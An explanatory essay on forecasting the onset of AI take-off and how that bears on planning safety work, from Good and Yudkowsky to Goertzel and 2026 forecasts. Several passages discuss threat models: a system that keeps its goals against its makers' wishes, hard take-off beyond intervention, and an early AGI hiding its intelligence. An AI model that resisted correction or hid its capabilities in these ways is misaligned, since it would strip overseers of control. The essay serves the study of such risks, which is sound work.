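# Can the Start of AI Take-off Be Predicted Well Enough to Plan Safety Work Around It?

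## What it means to predict the start of take-off

Take-off is a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems drive their own improvement and their capabilities rise much faster than before. The usual mechanism is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Researchers disagree about whether take-off will happen, but several now publish forecasts of its onset, the date it begins. People who work on AI safety read these forecasts because some safety work takes years, and much of it loses its value if it is finished after AI systems have begun to improve faster than anyone can follow.

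Suppose a piece of work takes S years from start to usable result (its lead time), and onset is T years from today. Work that starts today helps only if S is smaller than T. A planner has some control over S, since she can choose a different project or add more people, but she can only guess at T. She therefore needs a forecaster to estimate P(T > S), the probability that the work will be finished before onset. If she waits d years before starting, that probability becomes P(T > S + d), which is at best the same and usually lower.

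A single date is a poor substitute for the probability that a project will finish before take-off starts. Two forecasters might both put the median for the start four years away, and so give a four-year project an even chance of finishing in time. If the first is nearly sure of the date to within a year, he will think a two-year project almost certain to finish in time and a six-year project almost certain to finish too late. If the second thinks that next year and twenty years from now are both quite possible, she will give each of those projects a middling chance, and so advise a planner differently.

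Writing in his newsletter *thezvi* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz thought it realistic, though unlikely, that people would lose control of the future during 2027. He concluded that a good plan must not need longer than that, but must also have a fallback in case events take longer.

### Good's argument

The idea that machines might improve themselves at a runaway pace goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed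 to make, provided it was willing to tell them how to control it.

This argument doesn't imply a date, because it leaves open how long each round of improvement takes and how large each improvement is. Good made his forecast separately. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, and the website Boys Who Cried AI, which records such predictions, lists his as a failure. The failure is evidence that he misjudged the timing, but it doesn't affect the case for the mechanism.

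Good's explosion also starts with a machine that beats people at everything. That condition now looks stricter than necessary, because an AI skilled only at AI research could start the process. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce as they get better and faster at research and development (R&D), and the larger workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper uses the term "intelligence explosion" only for the case where this loop compresses years of advances into months or less.

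They concentrate on software because a better program can be used in further research almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Several things could still slow the loop. Each further advance may take more research than the last, and whether the loop then speeds up or dies away depends on the returns to research effort. Experiments need computing power, training needs data, and some tasks may resist automation. A large training run can take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. Chan and colleagues find the evidence on these frictions preliminary and mixed. They judge that productivity gains from automated research have not yet reached the level that would trigger an explosion, though the newest systems are probably getting close.

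### Speed, and the point of no return

A forecast of when take-off starts doesn't cover how fast it will go. If take-off begins in 2028, a safety project that finishes in 2030 may still do most of its good if take-off lasts ten years, but it would be useless if take-off lasts six months. Chan and colleagues expect progress during an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, so they want preparations in place beforehand. But they also give reasons why progress might be slower. AI could become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it does so in general, and new technologies need experiments and supply chains even if AI invents them.

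The start of take-off is also different from the date when it becomes too late to act. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo (2020) called that date the point of no return, the day on which people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now forecasts with a group called the AI Futures Project, was thinking about career planning. Someone considering a long training needs to know whether they will still be able to influence the outcome when they finish, and that ability may disappear years before any AI is in charge. In one of his examples, AI is still not very capable except at persuasion, but persuasion tools have made public life so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously any more. The point of no return has then passed, even though take-off as most forecasters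 define it may not have begun.

A commenter on the essay objected that a point of no return exists only relative to some set of interventions. In his analogy, when it becomes too late to stop a falling ball from hitting the ground depends on how strong a net you have. Kokotajlo agreed, and replied that he had always meant the ability of a particular group of people. The commenter was not satisfied, because he expected influence to decline gradually rather than disappear on a single day.

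The objection seems right, and it makes the idea more useful to a planner. Each kind of safety work has its own deadline. Measures against the theft of a model have to be in place before anyone tries to steal it, which may be well before onset. Governments have to agree on a treaty while they can still enforce it. Onset is a convenient stand-in for these deadlines, but where a project has a clearer one, T should be the time until that deadline.

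### Several dates under one name

People who forecast the start of take-off do not all forecast the same event. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives separate dates for the full automation of coding and for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's later updates fill in the steps between. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as an AI for which the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) as roughly an AI that a company would rather use on its own than have a team of the best human researchers without AI. A later step is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts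 at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

Another kind of milestone is a measured doubling in the pace of AI progress, which may already have happened. METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risk, spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports the central finding that, since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen almost twice as fast as before. METR's best estimate is 1.9 times as fast, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement is that progress has sped up by a factor of about two, and Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026) reports that METR allows for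 anything between 1.3 and 3.

| Milestone | Who dated it, and when | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress doubles at one company | METR, November 2026 | Perhaps reached by October 2026 |
| Automated coder | AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Median mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| SAR | Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 50% before 2029 |
| SAR | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Likely during 2027 |
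| TED-AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |

Such a list is easy to misread because its dates can refer to different milestones. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder at mid-2028. By November he expected a SAR, take-off's key milestone, in 2027. A SAR has to be able to run the research as well as code, so his forecast moved by more than the roughly one year between the two dates. Eli Lifland's change is easier to read because he stated it for one milestone. Mowshowitz quotes him as moving his median for a SAR from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz himself puts a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, which is a real disagreement with Lifland and colleagues because both sides mean the same thing by a SAR.

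Even the doubling is less certain than it looks. METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, and from this Lifland and colleagues derive that AI's help with research makes AI progress 1.7 times as fast. The total pace may therefore have doubled without AI alone having doubled it. Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the findings as showing that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, calling it plausible that the July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because Anthropic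 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The term RSI has the same problem. The Indian Express uses it for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with no human intervention. By that definition, RSI has not begun at Anthropic, where METR found that human researchers were still in control and that most of the speed-up came from their using AI as an assistant. If RSI means the two-part loop that Chan and colleagues describe, some of it is already running. Mowshowitz concedes that RSI has no fixed starting moment, but still finds it useful to speak of a point when it has clearly begun in earnest, with people less and less involved and each advance bringing the next one sooner.

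When take-off appears to start can also depend on what is measured. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that forecasters have relied too heavily on benchmarks, whose tasks are tidier than real work. He reports that the length of real internal tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the best-known forecasts implied. Planners who track benchmark scores could therefore place the start of take-off in a different year from those who track office work.

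Not everyone will see onset when it comes. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the share of AI research that AI systems carry out and the pace of AI progress, but they note that much of the data exists only inside the companies. The acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when its unreleased models are included. Someone outside the companies could easily learn of onset some months late.

### How long the work takes

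Forecasters have put far more effort into T than into S, and the lead times of safety work are known only to a rough order of magnitude. Evaluations, which test what a system can do and whether it is dangerous, take months; METR's study took 11 weeks. Many security measures, such as tighter limits on who can copy a model, probably also take months, though protection against a determined government would take longer.

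Alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, takes years and is not guaranteed to finish. The same is true of writing a moral specification, a statement of what an AI should value or do that is good enough to build into a system that may become more capable than its makers. Nobody has finished one, so any estimate of how long it will take is a guess. Treaties and the institutions to enforce them also take years. Chan and colleagues warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards of this sort can take years to set up, and that anyone who waits for the dangerous capabilities to appear before starting will finish too late.

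These lead times are uncomfortably long given the November forecasts. If a SAR arrives in 2027, only work that takes months will be ready before it. More work could be ready in time if S were shorter or T were longer. AI may shorten S, since it can speed up safety research as well as capabilities research. It will help least where the work depends on the physical world: Chan and colleagues give the example of a virus, which spreads by itself, and a vaccine, which people must manufacture, distribute and administer. People could also lengthen T by agreeing to slow development. Lifland and colleagues forecast a SAR in 2027 on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so such an agreement would change the date that planners are trying to predict.

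### Five positions

The oldest dispute is over what to do before general AI exists. Some want to finish the moral specification first, because they fear that take-off will follow an early general AI too soon to write one then. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and others would rather start by building a "baby AGI", a young artificial general intelligence that people can still teach and study, because they doubt that anyone can work out good machine ethics without one. Forecasters such as those at the AI Futures Project think trends and models can predict the start of take-off closely enough to plan around. Gradualists reply that AI's share in research will grow so smoothly that there will be no distinct start to predict. Others would give up on dates and have developers commit now to safeguards that take effect when AI systems reach a measured level of ability.

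## The case for finishing the moral specification first

If a moral specification takes twenty years to write, and nobody can tell when take-off is coming until a year or two beforehand, anyone who waits for a clear sign before starting will finish far too late. This is true whether take-off begins in 2027 or 2080, so a planner can accept the argument without having a view about the date.

People who want to finish the specification first also expect take-off soon after the first artificial general intelligence (AGI). They conclude that the work has to start now and be finished before anyone builds one.

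Most of this case comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In his early statement of it, he called for less than a finished moral code.

### A procedure instead of a code

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same idea to all of humanity. The AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agree.

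Agreement depends on how strong and settled people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them. A strong and settled wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a muddled preference held by 60%, and it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes turn out to be too contradictory or unpredictable, a young AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess. Yudkowsky had second thoughts about some of these rules before he published the essay, and wrote in it that it had become obsolete in two days.

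He preferred a procedure because he thought any short list of principles would leave out most of what people care about. If human motivation has 245 components, programmers who write down ten principles will capture, at best, rough copies of ten of them. A powerful AI that follows the list will then override the other 235 whenever they conflict with it. For example, it might keep people safe by restricting their liberty.

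CEV also provides a way to correct its designers' mistakes. It would first determine what procedure people would want in its place, so the programmers only have to write a starting version good enough to do that. Some mistakes would still be permanent. For example, if the starting version gave each person a separate wish, nobody could later change the rules for how those wishes interact. A collective procedure would be safer in this respect because it could always replace itself with an individual one.

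A workable starting procedure therefore has to exist before take-off. Yudkowsky expected programmers to tinker with it over years, and he assumed they would teach a generally intelligent AI to carry it out. His position is thus closer than one might expect to that of Goertzel, who argues that a young AGI has to come first. Yudkowsky also thought that choosing the goal was only moderately hard, and that the hardest part was designing any framework for a goal that would not wipe out humanity by accident. For instance, an AI trained to make people smile might end up filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

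### Why the work might take decades

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argue that the difficulty lies in human values themselves. They imagine a genie of unlimited power who will return in fifty years, demand a consistent set of moral principles, and enforce it to the letter throughout the universe for ever. Existing moral theories could have terrible results if enforced this way. A genie told to maximise pleasure may fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating one blissful moment. A genie told to minimise suffering could painlessly kill everyone. One told to satisfy people's desires may find it easier to rewire them so that they want only to lie on the ground. Sets of rules do no better, because rules conflict and leave cases out.

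Philosophers have worked on these problems for more than two thousand years without agreeing on an answer, so fifty more may not be enough. Muehlhauser and Helm do see promise in "ideal preference" theories, such as CEV, which are based on what people would want under better conditions. They also cite a paper Muehlhauser wrote with Anna Salamon in the same year for the view that giving an AI the right goals before it improves itself may be the only lasting solution.

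The genie comparison is less convincing in one respect than it was in 2012. Muehlhauser and Helm assumed a machine that responds only to exact specifications and has no common sense, while today's language models handle loosely worded requests fairly well. But a system can understand what people mean without being inclined to do it. In Yudkowsky's smiley-face example, the failure comes from what training leads the system to pursue, and better comprehension wouldn't obviously prevent it.

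The specification would also have to be right the first time. Programmers normally fix a bad program by stopping it and changing it, but they couldn't do that with a system powerful enough to keep its goals against their wishes. This is the main reason to finish the specification first. If people could still correct an AGI for ten years after switching it on, they could do much of the moral work during that time.

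Adding researchers may not shorten the lead time much either if most of the work is serial, because extra people speed up only the parts that can be done in parallel. If a twenty-year project contains ten years of steps that each depend on the one before, and ten years of work that a team can divide, then ten times as many researchers would cut it to eleven years, and no number of researchers would cut it below ten.

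Yudkowsky's account of his own progress is consistent with this. He made a large mistake about morality at sixteen and did not admit until he was twenty that there was a problem to solve. He found solutions more easily once he had a language to describe them, and he could not predict beforehand even what kind of solution he would find. One man's experience is weak evidence of how long a whole field would need, and there is better evidence on that question from other sources.

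He had another reason to expect the careful builders to lose ground. More computing power makes it easier to build a self-improving AI by trial and error, but in his view it doesn't help make one safe. Better hardware would bring onset closer while the lead time stayed the same. He was writing long before researchers could ask an AI system for help. Such help might now shorten even the serial steps, if people can check the results.

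### Why the date stays out of sight

In 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan replied on his blog to four of Yudkowsky's claims about dangerous AI. He agreed that AIs would not automatically be nice, but he saw no good reason to expect one to gain abilities very quickly. He also wished Yudkowsky had given a probability with a time frame.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that timing is the hardest part of the subject to forecast. If asked for a year, he would say that he did not know and that nobody else had good knowledge either. When he tried to infer a forecast from his own behaviour, he seemed to be planning for something 8 to 40 years away (2024 to 2056). He set the lower figure partly because he could do little in less than eight years, while more than forty would leave time to replan. The range is therefore better read as the futures he could usefully prepare for than as a prediction.

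He also thought that a coming breakthrough seems fifty years off to a mildly sceptical observer, and still seems fifty years off ten years later. Then something works and it seems five years off, when the true figure is anywhere from two to twenty. He treated the length of take-off as a separate question, though he expected it to be short. He would be "pretty shocked" if life was still going on as usual two years after an AGI could pass an hour's unrestricted test of every human ability. Caplan's disagreement matters most here, because if he is right that abilities will grow slowly, people will have time to work on the specification after the first AGI appears.

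A year later, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) supported his view of timing with historical cases. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky adds that Fermi later said nuclear power was fifty years off, two years before it happened, but admits that he has lost the citation. He had told Caplan the same story without that caveat.

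Yudkowsky argues that people say "fifty years" when they can't see how to build something, and that they feel this way whether it is two years away or fifty. Progress also depends on whoever knows most, so a typical expert's puzzlement is weak evidence about the leading project. And experts tend to judge difficulty by the tools they have, which can improve quickly. He guessed that a graduate student could do in a week what the whole field of neural networks could barely do five years earlier.

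He had once tested this at a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking them. The other predicted that no system would reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best recent result had been 50 to 60%. Within a couple of months a paper reported about 70%, which was still below the predicted limit but closed much of the gap.

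Yudkowsky chose the historical cases because the experts were wrong, and he doesn't count the times experts saw a breakthrough coming, so the cases don't measure how reliable expert forecasts are. They do show that a distinguished expert can badly misjudge how far off a breakthrough is, and he claims only slightly more than that. He grants that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years.

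A commenter on the essay offered a useful model, in which someone rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected number of further rolls is always twenty, even just before the last one, and the roller's reasoning is sound. Suppose onset works the same way, with a 5% chance each year. A ten-year project that starts today has a chance of 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%, of finishing first. If the planner plans to wait five years before starting, she learns nothing about the date by waiting, and the chance falls to 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46%, a loss of 14 percentage points.

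Breakthroughs are somewhat more predictable than dice rolls, because people close to them learn something about their timing. Yudkowsky notes that Fermi knew what was coming three months before his reactor ran, because he could already see how to do it. His essay rules out confident forecasts only beyond "a one- or two-year horizon", and only for people without access to the leading project. The November 2026 forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 fall within that horizon, and METR had access to Anthropic's internal data. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument can therefore take those forecasts seriously, but they would have come too late for anyone who had waited for them before starting on a specification.

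### Predicting the outcome without the date

Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that one can sometimes say useful things about the consequences of a development without being able to say when it will happen. He and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, based their 2025 book on that distinction, and its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional that gives no date.

The distinction is fair. An engineer can be sure that a bridge will collapse under a hundred-tonne lorry without knowing when such a lorry will cross. The distinction also means that critics can't refute the book's claim by pointing to failed forecasts of AGI. But the engineer has calculations and tests to support her confidence. Yudkowsky and Soares need separate grounds for theirs, and the difficulty of predicting when AGI will arrive doesn't provide them.

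The distinction also affects what people should do if onset is close. In 2004 Yudkowsky still hoped that a careful project could solve the problem before a careless one built a self-improving machine. If onset may be a year away and the specification needs decades, no amount of effort will finish the specification in time. The remaining option is to delay onset, and Yudkowsky and Soares call for a halt to development.

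### Warning signs short of an alarm

The fire-alarm essay takes its name from a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back for fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm gets them to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicts that AGI will have no such alarm, because people will always be able to argue about what any warning signs mean.

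Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thinks this misdescribes fires as well as AI. Grace (2021) points to a filmed rerun of the experiment in which the person sitting with actors stayed put even though an actual fire alarm was ringing. She also describes a 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop that killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had apparently wanted to finish their meals. She is unsure how much of that story to blame on embarrassment. Grace argues that people escape most fires, even though alarms often fail, because evidence builds up, discussion grows, and a few people speak early despite the embarrassment, which makes it easier for the next person. People can decide to act at any point in this process.

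A commenter on Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* found the evidence for this "remarkably slim" when a group has to act before the harm arrives, and gave the international response to COVID-19 as the main counterexample. Grace admits that the process doesn't look obviously up to the challenge, but she thinks it is far from hopeless.

Events since then don't clearly favour either Grace or Yudkowsky. The signs are open to argument, since METR's study of Anthropic did not settle whether the company had crossed its own threshold. But well-known scientists and company staff were willing to sign Chan and colleagues' paper, which looks like the gradual loss of embarrassment that Grace described. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who had allowed for something similar very near the end.

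For a planner, the disagreement is smaller than it seems. Grace also thinks that people underreact when others are watching, and she advises them to correct for it. She objects to treating the lack of an alarm as itself a reason for conviction. Her objection is a good argument for letting the evidence determine how much to spend, but a much weaker one for delaying work that takes decades, because the gradual process she describes could still produce agreement only a few years before onset.

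### A specification for a machine that nobody has built

A more damaging objection is that a specification written in advance may not fit the AI that is eventually built. Muehlhauser and Helm explicitly consider a future AI whose goals take the form of a utility function, a formula that assigns a value to each state of the world. They set aside the reinforcement learners of their own day, which try only to maximise a reward signal. The most capable systems of 2026 are neural networks whose behaviour comes from training, and their developers have no line of code in which to write a utility function. Even a formula perfected since 2012 would therefore be hard to use today.

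Yudkowsky replied in 2017 that people who put the work off until they understand AI better will have learned more by next year, but will then want to put it off again. He suggested that anyone who means to work on the problem later should stop every six months to devise the best scheme they can for aligning an AGI built with something like current technology, and publish it even if it isn't good enough. He conceded that future discoveries would show which lines of research were relevant. His advice guards against endless delay, but it assumes that planners will have to throw some of the work away.

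Another reply is that much of the work doesn't depend on the machine's design. Maximising pleasure would go wrong for the same reasons in a neural network as in a system built around a utility function. The questions of whose wishes should count and how to combine them when they conflict are also the same for both. CEV, as Yudkowsky says, leaves out the engineering altogether.

This reply covers less of the problem than its supporters need. The part that carries over from one design to another is mostly the choice of goal, which Yudkowsky himself rated as the easier part. How to make a system pursue that goal, and keep pursuing it as the system changes, depends heavily on the system's design. Researchers can start on both parts today, but they can't be confident they have finished the second until they can test their work on something close to the real system, and by then they may have very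 little time left.

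## The case for building a young AGI first and learning from it

Ben Goertzel proposes to deal with this difficulty by building an early version of the system before trying to finish the theory. He develops AGI, mainly through the open-source project OpenCog. The Singularity Institute (now MIRI) helped fund OpenCog in 2008, and he held the title of Director of Research at the Institute for a while, so he knew the people he disagreed with.

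Goertzel explained the disagreement in October 2010 in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, a blog post that the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, also published. The "Scary Idea" is that building an advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity but denied that anyone had shown this to be likely.

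### Why a theory of AI ethics would need experiments

Goertzel could not find a written argument for the Scary Idea, so he pieced one together from conversations. The argument starts from the claim that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Human values are also complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may soon drift away from them. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, it is fairly likely to go through a "hard take-off", in which it improves itself too fast for anyone to intervene. Unless it started from a provably friendly design, it will then probably have no respect for people's right to exist.

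He found the claim about random minds fairly plausible and doubted the rest. Human values seemed robust to him, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He didn't know how to estimate the odds of a hard take-off happening or of it ending well. He thought the odds of a good outcome would depend on features of the AGI that researchers could identify only by experimenting with early AGIs.

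He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would apply to a mathematical model of a computer, but a real computer obeys laws of physics that scientists may revise. The proof would also need a precise goal, and nobody knows how to define the everyday idea of safety precisely. People know their values largely through habit, empathy and remembered experience, so he expected an AGI to learn those values best by interacting with people. He suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical.

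He proposed instead that researchers build early-stage AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, video-game characters and robot butlers. They would study how these systems think and how ethically they behave, and use the results to develop a theory of both. Humanity would then decide whether to create a superhuman AI, pause, or build a guardian AI to watch over the world. He wrote that people would make this choice with "far better knowledge than we have right now".

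Other AGI researchers have reached the same conclusion. In *Safe Baby AGI* (2015), Bieger, Thórisson and Wang point out that an AGI must keep learning because it has to cope with situations its designers did not foresee. Its experience will shape its behaviour along with its design, so even someone with the full source code could not predict what it would do in the longer run. They conclude that the best hope for a safe AGI is to give it a good education.

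These arguments are strong for work that depends on how the system is built, but less convincing for questions of value, which people can study without an AGI. Goertzel's case is therefore a good reason to start experiments early, but not to put off moral theory until they are done.

### How to bring up an AGI

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel told Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, that about half of the OpenCog design had been implemented. He expected the finished system to have "a sort of idiot savant childlike mind", and thought people would have to teach it about the world, much as parents and teachers do with children.

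*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) describes what that education might involve. Goertzel and Pitt think ethical judgement draws on several kinds of memory. A person may compare a situation with earlier ones, reason from a principle, or do the right thing out of habit, and an ethically mature AGI would need to do all three. The order of the lessons also matters, because an AGI that has not yet learned to share with its peers will get little from a lecture on the abstract nature of justice.

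The plan was for human players to teach OpenCog's game characters inside a shared virtual world. The AGI would talk to its teacher and watch how the teacher treated others. If the teacher broke his own rules, the AGI could ask why, and might learn something subtle about human ethics from the answer.

Goertzel and Pitt also want to give the AGI a strong built-in motive to consult people and other AGIs whenever it changes its own program. They accept that this may slow its self-improvement, because it should also make sudden trouble less likely. A long childhood would therefore depend partly on designers choosing to impose it, and a less careful team could leave it out.

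Their plan also needs some statement of human values. Goertzel and Pitt would rather people worked out what they want themselves, through long discussions between those who disagree deeply, than have a program do it, as in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. They model these discussions on a method that negotiators used in South Africa as apartheid ended, in which opponents explored possible futures together in detail. They want the results in time to shape the goals of the first powerful AGIs, so their deadline is much like that of people who would write the specification first, although they would accept a rougher document.

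### Which takes longer

It is unclear who first compared how long a young AGI would stay young with how long a moral specification would take to write. Goertzel and Pitt came close in 2012, when they wrote that practical work towards human-level AGI was "in no danger of outpacing associated ethical theorizing". But they were comparing the speed of two fields of research at the time, and the sentence includes no estimate of how many years either piece of work would need, or how long people would have between a young AGI and take-off.

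Goertzel had compared the difficulty of the two tasks a year earlier, in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He thought researchers could plausibly reach human-level AI through a series of moderate breakthroughs, with ordinary science and engineering in between, while Yudkowsky's proposals seemed to need "astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science". If he was right, AGI will probably arrive before the specification.

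Goertzel and Pitt also argued for building AGI as soon as possible. Hardware, programming languages and algorithms keep improving, so a team working from the same ideas will progress more slowly today than in ten years. They wanted as much AGI development as possible to happen while the tools were still slow, so that ethical theory could keep up. If everyone waited, people who cared little about ethics could later rush ahead using brute force. Yudkowsky also thought better hardware would help careless builders most, but he concluded that the safety work had to come first.

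Their advice depended, as they acknowledged, on AGI progress being slow at the time. It is hard to call progress slow in 2026, when some forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher within about a year. Their reasoning could still favor starting now over starting in 2036, but they hoped to do the work while tools were slow, and that period has largely passed.

### Whether the childhood would last, and whether anyone could tell

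Building a young AGI first helps only if the young stage lasts long enough for people to do the research they want to do during it. Goertzel gave reasons for optimism in a 2010 essay but did not estimate how many years the stage would last. He thought a hard take-off was very unlikely until an AGI had "very obviously" shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual. He and Pitt later conceded that the speed of AGI progress would determine whether there was time to revise their ideas along the way.

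Muehlhauser did not challenge him on this. He began their dialogue by listing points on which they seemed to agree, including that AGI would transform the world "after a slow or hard takeoff". What to work on first depends mostly on whether takeoff is slow or hard, but neither of them returned to the difference.

Muehlhauser and Goertzel also disagreed about whether advanced AIs would want to improve themselves. Muehlhauser expected that they would, because a more capable system is better able to achieve its goals. If he was right, a young AGI might try to become more capable as soon as it could. Muehlhauser relied on an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, which Goertzel thought held only for separate AIs competing for resources. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Muehlhauser replied that the argument didn't need competition, and cited a version by the philosopher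 Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argues that certain intermediate aims would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Goertzel answered that "a wide range" does not mean nearly all, and that careful engineers need not build an AGI with those aims.

Goertzel has a point about the wording, but it does little to reassure a planner. Someone would have to design an exception and show that it works, which would add to the safety work that needs to fit into the young stage.

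People would also have to recognise the young stage while it lasted, which Bieger and colleagues thought would be easy. An early AGI would have little knowledge and few resources, and it couldn't win over its developers or hide its intelligence. The developers should be able to see if it was rapidly improving itself or learning dangerous skills. Since nobody expects an AI to go from harmless to threatening in a single step, the developers would have a chance to intervene.

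Bieger and colleagues warned that an AGI could acquire vast amounts of knowledge once it could read and use the internet. Today's language models learn from a large part of the internet's text in their initial training, before developers do most of the work of teaching them how to behave, so they never go through the ignorant infancy that this argument relies on. They also have more factual knowledge than any person but make some mistakes that a child wouldn't, which makes it hard to say how mature they are.

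Goertzel's general expectation has held up better. Developers have had several years with systems that can converse and reason about almost any subject, and no hard take-off has followed so far. They have used that time to study real systems, as he recommended, though nobody knows how much of it is left.

### Buying time with an AI Nanny

Goertzel's plan also assumes that people can act on what they learn. He wanted humanity to consider a pause as one option, yet he wrote in the same essay that the human race would not voluntarily halt technological progress. Goertzel and Pitt thought a ban would fail even after an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that convinces the public and politicians that human-level AGI is near, because some countries would press on if others stopped. A ban before that moment would have to separate AGI research from ordinary, useful AI, and they thought nobody could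 draw that line clearly enough for a law. Researchers might therefore learn from a young AGI that the next step was too dangerous and still be unable to stop someone else from taking it.

Goertzel reluctantly proposed an "AI Nanny" as a way out of this position, though he dislikes bosses and bureaucracies. The Nanny would be an AGI somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would prevent anyone from developing technologies that threatened its mission, and would help to end disease and scarcity in the meantime. Its designers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure he admitted was arbitrary.

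Goertzel thought people could build an AI Nanny in a couple of decades if they really tried, and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. They would have to finish it before take-off began, and it could then delay take-off by up to two centuries. That would give them far more time to work on moral theory than they would have under any current forecast.

According to the LessWrong entry *nanny ai*, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a Nanny safe would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems of making any AI friendly. Goertzel complained that they had not explained why. He thought the hardest problem was keeping an AI's goals stable while it repeatedly rewrites itself, which a Nanny would not need to do. Muehlhauser agreed that the idea deserved several papers, but expected that an advanced AI would want to improve itself.

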